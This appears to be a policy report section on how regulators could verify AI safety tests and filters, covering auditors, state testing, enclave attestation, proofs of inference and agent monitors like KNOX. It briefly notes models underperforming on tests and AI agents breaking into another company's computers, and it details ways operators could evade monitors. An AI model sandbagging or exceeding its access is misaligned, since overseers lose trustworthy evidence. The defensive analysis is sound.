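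Brundage and colleagues propose two bodies to oversee AI auditors. An accreditation programme run by the evaluation field would certify auditors in different tiers and specialties. An "auditor of auditors" above it would set standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model this second body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. The proposed body would be a non-profit outside the civil service so that it could keep pace with the industry, but the government would approve its standards.

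California has started to build a state system for overseeing AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 has the state set qualifications and standards for "independent verification organizations", according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The registry doesn't have to be fully operational until 1 January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. If California began in 2027 to require evidence of safety tests and filters before a model's release, and accepted auditors' reports as evidence, it might have to judge for two years which auditors to believe without a complete registry.

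Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors, but a competent one may still be lenient with a client. This risk depends partly on who pays the auditor, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats it as a separate problem from expertise.

### The auditors promised in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they worked, and have a board committee review the results. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps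 law.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That assessment would cover a model that breaks into other companies' computers against its developer's wishes, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. It covers misuse less well, because a model that answers a poisoner's questions may be working as its designers intended, unless they also designed it to refuse.

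*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for the accord, which originally had none. Each company is to hire its auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before there are any standards to audit against. The companies also write the standards themselves, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had met a very weak one. Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

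Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing them (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord may still help a later release gate, because six large companies will have had to find auditors and work out how to give them access. But a regulator couldn't treat the existence of an auditor as evidence about any particular model.

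### Auditors inside the laboratories

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would require large frontier developers to accept "embedded evaluators" assigned by the state. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) defines these developers as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. All frontier developers, whatever they spend, would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them.

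An evaluator who works inside the company can catch things that a visiting auditor would probably miss. They can watch a test as it runs, count the attempts, and hear that engineers have been using an unreleased model for months. Since the state assigns the evaluator, the company can't choose a lenient one. However, an evaluator who spends every day with the engineers may come to share their views. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators to reduce this risk, although each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

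AB 1 would also widen the law's reach by lowering the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 training operations to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly endorses the bill but expects fixes to its technical problems. The model that Tarnside downloaded took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, so it would count as a frontier model. The bill still wouldn't cover Tarnside, because it applies to companies that train such models. The state could therefore send an evaluator to the original developer, if that developer spends enough and California has jurisdiction over it, but nobody would be checking the host's filter.

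Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years after enactment.

### Tests run by the state

If Tarnside submits its model and the government runs the test, Tarnside can't invent the score or hide nine bad attempts. It could still deceive the testers by submitting something other than what customers will get. The model might also underperform without any instruction from Tarnside.

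#### The American agreements

CAISI, the testing body in the US Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. An executive order in June kept the arrangement voluntary. Meta, which published the LLaMA weights, was not among the companies named in May.

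*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the developers give CAISI models with few or no guardrails. This is the right access for measuring capability, because refusals would otherwise hide some of what the model can do. To judge a service like Tarnside's, CAISI would also have to test the model with the filter on.

The testing group, TRAINS, draws on several departments and security agencies and focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Government specialists can use classified knowledge that private auditors don't have. For example, an official who knows how a real weapons programme failed can test whether the model would have solved that problem, but can't publish the test.

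However, outsiders can't easily check the work. The administration hasn't disclosed the terms of its agreements, and TRAINS hadn't named the benchmarks it would use. The public therefore doesn't know how long CAISI gets with each model, or whether a developer can object to publication of a bad result. Taking part is also voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay away.

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model, so it could download Tarnside's model and test it. It did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it compared with other language models on nine public benchmarks and one of its own, which involved moving software tools from one programming language to another. Those ten tests measured general ability in areas such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity, so they couldn't replace a study of biological weapons.

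#### The British institute

AISI in London also needs developers' cooperation to access closed models before release. It is the larger of the two bodies, with more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

Tests before a launch have to fit the developer's schedule. When AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources and might have found more with longer. A release gate could remove this pressure by holding the launch until the testers finish, though each week of delay would cost the developer money.

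AISI stated in 2024 that it wasn't a regulator, that its evaluations weren't comprehensive assessments of safety and that it didn't aim to designate any system as safe. Its reports describe what a model did under stated conditions. In the Zero Energy test, the model ran with its cyber safeguards switched off. A regulator that wanted to base licences on AISI's reports would also have to set a pass mark and test the safeguards.

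#### Sharing the work

*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* objects that compulsory government tests would slow American developers and could help those developers use regulation to hold back open-source competitors. The second worry is serious for hosts of open-weight models, which have the least money to spend on compliance.

Government capacity is an even tighter limit. Companies in China had filed 663 language models by December 2025. If CAISI spent its whole $15 million budget on testing that many in a year, it would have about $22,600 per model, enough for 11 days of one auditor's time at the rate assumed above. That would cover running a standard set of questions, but not having skilled attackers spend several weeks trying to get past a filter.

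The state could test far fewer models if it tested each set of open weights once and let every host rely on the result. Each host would still need someone to test its own filter, and an accredited auditor could do that at AAL-1 in a few weeks, using questions the regulator had drawn. The auditor could send some of the questions from ordinary customer accounts, which would make it harder for a host to hide a special filter for the audit. In the months between audits, the regulator would have only the director's signed promise that the filter was still on.

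## Hardware and cryptographic proof that a test or filter ran

Two technologies could give Tarnside's regulator better evidence than a director's promise, directly from the computer that does the work. The processor can sign a report stating which program it is running, or the operator can produce a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer. The signed report now adds little overhead, but the regulator has to trust the company that made the chip. The proof doesn't require that trust, but producing it takes tens of times as long as running the model.

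### Hashes, enclaves and signed reports

Both technologies rely on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a string. The 100 billion weights of Tarnside's model therefore have a hash that fits on one line, which the regulator can compute from the published weights. A company can also publish the hash of a file it keeps secret, which stops it from claiming later that it meant a different file.

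But a hash doesn't show which file a computer used. Tarnside could send the regulator the hash of the approved filter and then run a weaker one. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can show which filter ran. It is an isolated part of a computer, often called an enclave, whose hardware encrypts the memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what is inside. Remote attestation uses the hardware to show an outsider which program the enclave contains.

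Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the steps. For Tarnside they would be:

1. **Load.** Tarnside starts a program in the enclave that puts every request through the filter and sends only permitted ones to the model.
2. **Measure.** The hardware hashes the program as it loads. This hash is the program's measurement. If the filter's threshold is part of the program, changing the threshold changes the measurement.
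3. **Run.** The program takes in a request, produces an answer, and hashes the two together.
4. **Sign.** The hardware signs a document containing the measurement and the hash of the request and answer, using a key that Tarnside can't extract.
5. **Verify.** The regulator checks that the signature traces back to the hardware company, that the measurement matches the approved program, and that the second hash matches the request and answer it was shown.

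In symbols, the signed document is

σ = Sign(m, d), where m = Hash(program) and d = Hash(request, answer)

Tarnside could still turn the filter off and resend last month's report. The usual remedy, described in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), is for the verifier to first send a random number that the hardware includes in the signed report. An old report won't contain the right number.

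The regulator can work out the expected measurement most easily if the program's source code is public. Secret material, such as a closed model's weights, can enter the enclave afterwards as data. The public program then hashes that data and adds the hash to the report. A regulator could therefore approve a filter and recognise it later by its hash, without publishing the filter for attackers to study.

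### Running a secret test on a secret model

In safety testing, a developer often wants to keep its weights secret and an auditor wants to keep its questions secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-protocol design that lets both put their secrets into one enclave. The design is also meant to let customers check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

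The prepare protocol is optional. Some enclaves have too little memory for a full-size model, so the developer may need to quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The enclave generates a fresh pair of encryption keys and publishes the public one with an attestation. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts the model and uploads it. The enclave decrypts the model, makes the smaller version, and publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the two. Outsiders then know that the small model came from the large one, without having seen either.

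In the audit protocol, a new enclave again publishes a public key. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted test code and questions that it agreed on with the regulator beforehand. The test runs in a sandbox inside the enclave so neither side's code can interfere with the measurements. It produces a single overall result, which the enclave signs together with hashes of the model, test code and questions. The enclave then publishes the signed record in a public log.

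In the inference protocol, which covers ordinary use, an enclave downloads the audit record from the log, loads the developer's model and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the record. The customer sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer with an attestation that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the audit result. If the answer is dangerous, the customer can take the answer and attestation to the regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

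The audit protocol would solve two of the regulator's problems with Tarnside. Tarnside could run the 1,000 secret questions on rented machines without seeing the questions. It would also be hard for Tarnside to run the test ten times and report only the best score, because each new enclave has a new key. The auditor has to encrypt the questions again for every run, so it can count the runs. Schnabl and colleagues' design doesn't cover attacks that only block communication, so Tarnside could cut the network connection to keep a bad result out of the log. But the auditor would notice that it had sent questions and received no result.

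#### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which runs on ordinary processors without a graphics chip (GPU). They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with each weight cut to 4 bits, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. For comparison, they ran the same tests without an enclave and on a GPU with 16-bit weights.

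| Setup | Dollars per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same machine price as the enclave | 3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | 0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

By these figures the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction compares the processor without an enclave ($2.61) with the GPU. Adding the enclave roughly doubles the processor's cost. Most of the difference comes from running a language model on a processor badly suited to it.

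The audit is cheap even at the prototype's price. If each of the 1,000 questions uses 500 tokens, including the answer, the whole test uses 500,000 tokens and costs $29. It would take about three days in the enclave, compared with 41 minutes on the GPU. For ordinary use, ten million requests of the same length would cost $290,000 in the enclave and $6,000 on the GPU, and Tarnside's model is much larger than the one in the prototype.

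The small model also creates a problem for a release gate, because the developer may audit the 4-bit version and then sell the full one, relying on the signed link between them. In the prototype, the 4-bit model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge than the 16-bit one, partly because of the lost precision and partly because it had less room for context. A regulator that tested the 4-bit model for dangerous biological knowledge might therefore underestimate how much the full model has, so it should insist on testing the version that goes on sale.

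#### Enclaves on graphics chips

That has become much easier since 2025, because newer GPUs have their own TEEs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports 11.5% to 20.2% less throughput on a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, when it serves many requests at once. This overhead is far lower than Schnabl and colleagues expected. They estimated that a production version on GPUs would cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use. Intel TDX is the matching technology on the main processor and isolates a whole virtual machine.

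*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a performance loss of 1% to 3% on Nvidia's newer B200 after careful configuration, compared with 30% to 40% for standard software with its usual settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in a low number, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same physical machine, which is the right way to measure the loss.

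Tarnside's model would also have to fit in the GPU's protected memory. At 8 bits per weight, 100 billion weights take up about 100 gigabytes, more than the 80 on one H100. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari) reported that GPU enclaves could not yet span several chips and rated them as needing more research before governments could rely on them for workload checks. By June, Asad and Grunseid were measuring the overhead of encrypted traffic between B200s. Protecting a model on a few linked chips therefore looks feasible now, but protecting a training run on thousands of them is a much bigger job.

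### Proving that a filter ran

A host has to prove that its filter runs on every request, whereas an auditor has to prove only that a test ran once. Jin and colleagues built Proof-of-Guardrail for hosts. They worked with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can run as a chatbot on services such as Telegram. A public wrapper program contains the filter, which they call a guardrail, and handles everything that goes into or comes out of the agent. The developer's agent enters the enclave only after the hardware has measured the wrapper, so the agent's instructions stay private.

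They then tried to cheat by changing a line of the filter's code ten times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times, and the answer shown to the user 100 times. Verification correctly failed in all 210 cases.

Generating answers and running the filters took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave than outside it. Each attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5 milliseconds. The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 machine that could otherwise run the agent. Still, a full year on the enclave machine would cost only about $1,700, compared with $91 on the other.

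These figures don't cover running a filter model inside the enclave. In the experiments, both the agent's language model and the filter model, Llama Guard 3, ran on outside companies' servers, and the program in the enclave sent them text over the internet. The attestation therefore proved that the program had called a service offering Llama Guard 3, but not that the service had run the real model. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier whether to trust such services. A regulator shouldn't trust them, at least for a filter against biological weapons, and should require Tarnside to run the filter model inside the enclave.

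The filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe cases in the test, and 41% of the cases it flagged were safe. Every unsafe answer it missed could still come with a valid proof that the filter had run. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. They add that a dishonest developer can study the public filter and write an agent that gets around it.

Proof-of-Guardrail and Attestable Audits both let the customer verify the attestation. This works well when the customer wants protection, for example from bad financial advice. But Tarnside's filter exists to stop some of its customers, and a poisoner who finds an unfiltered server won't complain that the attestation is missing. The regulator, or an auditor working for it, therefore has to collect and check the reports itself.

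### Recording what an agent does

A filter that reads text can miss what an agent does with its tools. The EU AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments where companies can test AI systems before selling them, but doesn't specify the technology. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built one from trusted execution environments (TEEs), using Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100 GPU.

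KNOX uses two models. A planner reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the task should need, and an executor then carries out the task. Only the executor reads web pages, emails and other outside material, which may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Three components turn this into evidence for a regulator.

- **The policy manifest** sets out what the executor may do on this task. It contains the planned tool calls in order, the operating-system functions they need, the laws that apply, and the conditions for stopping.
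- **The reference monitor** compares each proposed action with the manifest and blocks whatever doesn't match. For legal questions, which no exact comparison can settle, it asks a separate language model to act as judge.
- **The execution record** lists every action and whether the monitor allowed it.

The record is a chain of hashes. For entry i,

c(i) = Hash(c(i − 1), position, contents)

Each value depends on the one before it, so deleting, altering or reordering an entry changes the final value. The hardware signs only that final value and a hash of how the entries branch when several agents share a task. Any number of regulators can then check the whole record without contacting the company.

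Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three open-weight executors and simulated versions of 333 tools, such as Gmail and Slack. In the legal test, which covered European data protection law and American health privacy law, they checked whether the monitor would stop the agent from sending someone's data to the wrong recipient.

| Executor | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
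|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

The same judge made all of these decisions, so a regulator can't assume that a judge will work as well with one agent as with another. With Gemma, nearly one in five unlawful disclosures went through, and the record would accurately show that the monitor had checked and approved each of them.

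The monitor stopped 100% of unplanned tool calls with every executor, because any call that differs from the plan has a different hash. This also means it blocks harmless changes, such as trying a second website when the first is down. The monitor alone stopped only 74% of attempts to use forbidden operating-system functions, because it doesn't have access to what happens inside a tool. Adding restrictions in the operating system raised this to 100% on a set of 100 cases. But the hardware's signature covers the state of the machine at launch and doesn't directly show that those later restrictions were in place. Duddu and colleagues say that including the restrictions in the measurement would fix this.

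KNOX added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the slowdown from the TEE itself. Duddu and colleagues put that slowdown below 7%, but one of the studies they cite, the H100 benchmark, found losses of 11.5% to 20.2%.

They suggest that a regulator could allow an agent onto the market if the share of blocked actions stays under some limit. That would be an outcome gate backed by very good evidence. The regulator would have to choose the tasks, though, since a company could keep the share low by testing its agent on easy ones. A biology version would also depend on the weakest component, a judge like the one that missed a fifth of the disclosures with Gemma, because nobody can list every dangerous answer in advance for exact matching.

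### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A cryptographic proof of inference starts with a commitment, usually a hash-based fingerprint of the model's weights. The operator then proves that the committed model produces a particular answer to a particular prompt. If the proof also hides the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

Checking such a proof takes much less work than running the model again. A simple example shows how that is possible. Suppose Tarnside claims that multiplying two large matrices, A and B, gives C. The regulator could redo the multiplication, which takes about n³ steps by the ordinary method for matrices with n rows and columns. Or it could pick a random list of numbers r and check whether

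A(Br) = Cr

This takes only about n² steps, and a wrong C almost never passes, because Tarnside can't know in advance which r the regulator will pick. Language models consist largely of matrix multiplications. Modern systems apply related random checks to the whole computation without a live exchange of messages.

These cryptographic proofs used to be very slow. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists a system called zkLLM that took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, and another that took 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion. In September 2026, Ansari found that none of the four vendors in a survey of governance tools sold products that provide such proofs. Two systems released in November 2026 have made the proofs practical for some purposes.

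Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model produced an output, and suggested that such proofs could help check whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve hides the model's weights. Solberg's *Sable* (2026), a paper on a competing system, reports that FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100 it proves about 111 tokens per second, in windows of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof covers only one token of output. That is enough for a multiple-choice test answered with a letter, but not for a test of whether a long answer contains dangerous instructions. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable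 inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including the point at which it stops. On one GPU, it took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At public GPU prices, the proof cost 6.4 cents. Each proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on an ordinary processor core. Sable doesn't hide the weights, so it is unsuitable for a closed model but acceptable for Tarnside's, whose weights anyone can download.

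Proving a thousand test questions of that length would cost $64 and take about 26 hours on one GPU. If the cost grows in proportion to the model's size, Tarnside would pay about $200, which it could easily afford once. Proving ten million customer requests would cost $640,000 even for the smaller model, which is 16% of Tarnside's annual sales.

FlashProve and Sable also don't prove what an ordinary server runs. GPUs round their arithmetic, and the rounding varies slightly from run to run, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text and scored 81.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. For the proof to be meaningful, Tarnside would have to sell the whole-number version, and the licence would apply to that version.

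#### Proving only a sample

Some methods reduce the computing needed for a proof by checking only part of the model's work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reveals the model's internal values along one path through the network. The method takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM, but its proof is nearly 20 times larger. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) samples pieces of the computation from a model running in its normal form, so it does not need the whole-number version of the model.

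Song acknowledges that, because the proof relies on sampling, a provider using the default settings could replace almost half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, which changes nearly all of the computation. The same settings would be unsuitable for a safety test, where replacing a few words can turn a dangerous answer into a refusal. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof.

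#### Which kind of evidence suits a release gate

| Evidence | Cost compared with ordinary running | Can the operator see the test questions? | What the regulator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an H100 | 11.5–20.2% less throughput | No | The chip makers, and whoever can touch the machine |
| Enclave on a B200, well configured | 1–3% less throughput | No | The same |
| Sable | 41–50 times the running time | Yes | The mathematics and the checking program |
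| FlashProve | 71–93 times the running time, by Song's account | Yes | The same |

The third column matters for secret tests. A zero-knowledge proof hides the model from the regulator, but the company running the model must see the questions to compute the answers. After one test, Tarnside would have all 1,000 questions and could tune its filter to them. A regulator would therefore need new questions for each application if it relied on these proofs, but could use the same questions for longer if it relied on enclaves.

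The proofs are better suited to spot checks afterwards. If Tarnside has to keep a log of its requests and answers, the regulator can pick 1,000 requests at random and have Tarnside prove whether the approved filter blocks each one. If the filter blocks a request that Tarnside answered, the regulator has caught a violation. This kind of proof can't show when a computation happened, so it can't show that Tarnside ran the filter before answering. But if the filter would have allowed every answered request in the sample, skipping it did no harm in those cases. The weakness of this check is that Tarnside could omit from the log any requests it doesn't want anyone to check.

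### What a valid report leaves unproved

A valid attestation proves that a particular program ran on a particular input, but not that the test was any good. Bicakci writes that remote attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision". If the regulator chose 1,000 easy questions, Tarnside can prove beyond reasonable doubt only that its service handled 960 easy questions correctly.

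The regulator also has to trust the hardware vendor, because whoever controls the signing keys can sign a report about a program that never ran. Amazon both supplies the hardware for Nitro Enclaves and runs the data centre, so if it applied for a licence for its own model, it would be vouching for itself. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on several vendors' hardware and letting each party decide which to believe. This protects the result but puts the secrets at greater risk, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them. For example, if three technologies each had an independent 5% chance of being secretly broken, and the regulator accepted only results on which all three agreed, the chance that a cheat could forge all three would be about one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one would leak the test questions would be about 14%.

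Enclaves have a poor record against determined attackers. Ansari lists successful attacks on SGX, an earlier Intel design, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Some newer attacks require physical access. Duddu and colleagues cite three papers from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory to extract secrets, and one paper describes its equipment as low-cost. KNOX's designers exclude physical attacks altogether and say its security would hold only after manufacturers add defences against them. Schnabl and colleagues counted physical attackers among the threats but relied on memory encryption to stop them, which now looks optimistic.

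Excluding physical attacks is reasonable when a bank rents a protected machine from a cloud company, because the bank only needs protection from a stranger. It's harder to accept in licensing, where the regulator is checking the company that runs the machine. A frontier developer with its own data centre could tamper with the chips directly, while Tarnside, which rents its chips, would need help from someone at the cloud company. The regulator could therefore give more weight to attestations from data centres the applicant doesn't control, and require seals, cameras or surprise inspections for developers that own their hardware.

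An attestation also can't rule out other copies of the model running elsewhere. Tarnside could pass the test in one enclave, run its filtered service in a second, and sell unfiltered access from an ordinary server. Every report from the two enclaves would still be true. Detecting or preventing this takes other methods, such as probing the public service for a swapped model or building chips that won't work without a licence.

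### What Tarnside could prove today

Tarnside could assemble a fairly strong application with hardware already on the market. It would publish the source code of a small program that loads the model and the filter, checks their hashes, and blocks any answer the filter hasn't cleared. The regulator would read the code, compile it, compute the expected measurement, and confirm that the model's hash matches the public weights.

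The auditor would then encrypt the 1,000 questions for an enclave running that program. Tarnside would supply the machine and see only the final score, 960 out of 1,000. The signed result would name the model, the filter, the threshold and the set of questions. This would prevent most of the simple deceptions that a signed declaration allows. Tarnside couldn't invent the score, test one filter and name another, or hide nine failed attempts from the auditor.

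After approval, Tarnside would serve customers from the same program. The regulator could request a fresh attestation at any time, with a new random number for each request, and check whether the measurement still matched. If an engineer relaxed the threshold, the measurement in the next report would be different. The program could also keep a running count of the requests it had handled, as a chain of hashes like the one in KNOX. Comparing that count with Tarnside's invoices would give the regulator a rough idea of whether much of the traffic was bypassing the program.

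The cost depends mostly on the chip. Suppose Tarnside spends $2 million a year renting GPUs and uses all their capacity. To make up for the lost throughput, it would need another $260,000 to $510,000 worth of H100s, or $20,000 to $62,000 worth of B200s with careful configuration. With the standard settings that Asad and Grunseid measured, the extra cost on B200s would be at least $850,000, more than the larger of the two audits priced earlier. A firm with a dozen staff may not have anyone who can tell good settings from bad ones, so a regulator could help small hosts by publishing a tested configuration.

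It would also have to keep up with changes to Tarnside's software. Any change to the program, even a security fix, changes the measurement. After a fix, Tarnside's reports won't match the approved measurement until an official has looked at the new version and added it to the list.

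## Who decides on release, and what limits the decision

The official who adds new software versions to that list would probably also decide whether Tarnside gets a licence. Suppose Tarnside's application is complete, its service blocked 960 of 1,000 requests, above the pass mark of 950, and the hardware reports show the filter running. A legislature still has to settle whether the official must grant the licence, how long they can take to decide, and what Tarnside can do if the official refuses. In 2026, American officials held back models from two companies before Congress had settled any of these questions.

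### How much freedom to give the official

Lawyers call a permit "shall issue" if the official must grant it to anyone who meets the conditions, and "may issue" if the official can still refuse. Under a shall-issue rule, Tarnside knows that a score of 950 is enough, and nobody can hold up its licence to extract a favour. But the official must approve the service even if the test misses a flaw, for example if a student finds a way around the filter the day before and the 1,000 questions don't cover it. Under a may-issue rule, the official could refuse for that reason, but could also refuse because somebody in the government dislikes Tarnside's owner, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason was the real one. A workable compromise is to make approval automatic unless the official gives a written safety reason that Tarnside can answer.

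The law also needs a deadline for the decision and a rule for whether release is allowed or blocked if the official misses it. American drug regulation uses both defaults. A company can start testing an experimental drug on volunteers 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration stops it, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes.

Whether silence counts as approval or refusal matters most when the agency is short of staff. Suppose a regulator can review 400 applications a year but receives 663, the number of models that companies had filed in China by December 2025. If silence counts as approval, 263 models a year, or 40%, go on sale unexamined. If silence counts as refusal, a company that applies at the end of the first year waits about eight months, and later applicants wait longer. The default could depend on whether a mistake is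 reversible. Silence could count as approval for Tarnside, which can switch its service off, and as refusal for a developer about to publish dangerous weights. In both cases the law should limit how often the official can pause the deadline by asking for more evidence.

Tarnside also needs to know what standard it must meet. The regulator can keep the 1,000 questions secret and still publish the pass mark, the subjects and the marking method. If the pass mark is secret too, Tarnside can't tell whether it is ready to apply, and outsiders can't check whether a competitor got a licence with a lower score.

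If the official refuses and gives written reasons, Tarnside can learn what to fix and an appeal body has something to review. That body should be able to order the official to grant the licence. If it can only send the case back, the same official may refuse again a month later with better-argued reasons.

Finally, the regulator needs a way to suspend a licence quickly when somebody discovers a danger, but a suspension without an expiry date can become a permanent ban that nobody had to justify.

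### What the American government did in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began preparing an executive order on such models. According to the lobbying firm BGR, President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after the former White House AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, though some people in the industry wanted 14 days.

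Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the 90-day window to 30 days. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls it nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. Sean Cooksey of BGR called the shorter window a minor win for the industry but said the general fear that a voluntary system would become mandatory remained.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Through the framework, developers could give the government early access to those models and help it choose the trusted partners.

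Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Under section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court.

The order leaves open most questions about how to decide on a release. The 30 days cover only the period before release to trusted partners, so the order doesn't limit how long partners may have a model before the public does. It also sets no passing score and no procedure for handling a model that worries the testers. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, a model that could help someone grow a pathogen might never qualify as a covered model.

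Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model. It did so through an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence to export a particular item (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The letter came after researchers discovered that users could get around the models' safeguards. Although export law concerns foreigners, the controls ended public access to the models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That makes some sense for an online service, since a company can't easily tell which customers are foreign.

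OpenAI then previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working toward general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, by which time the public had waited 12 days longer than OpenAI had planned.

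The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, around the order's deadline, but didn't publish it. So a company preparing a model that autumn could learn the terms only from the government.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together created a licensing system, although no single step did. The government decides which models count, who may use them early and when everyone else may. The framework is officially voluntary, but every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank infers that OpenAI had this in mind when it agreed to the limited preview. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim and colleagues lend some support to this view by describing the full licensing regime in the MONITOR Act as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current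 approach.

The law firm Ropes & Gray had predicted a milder version of this when the order came out. It warned that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected standards when many companies join, and that a company that stays out may face informal pressure. It also noted that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria.

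In the order, the administration says its policy is to work collaboratively with companies and avoid "overly burdensome regulation". Section 3(c) rules out reading the framework as a licence requirement. OpenAI's description of its preview fits this, since the company described a request.

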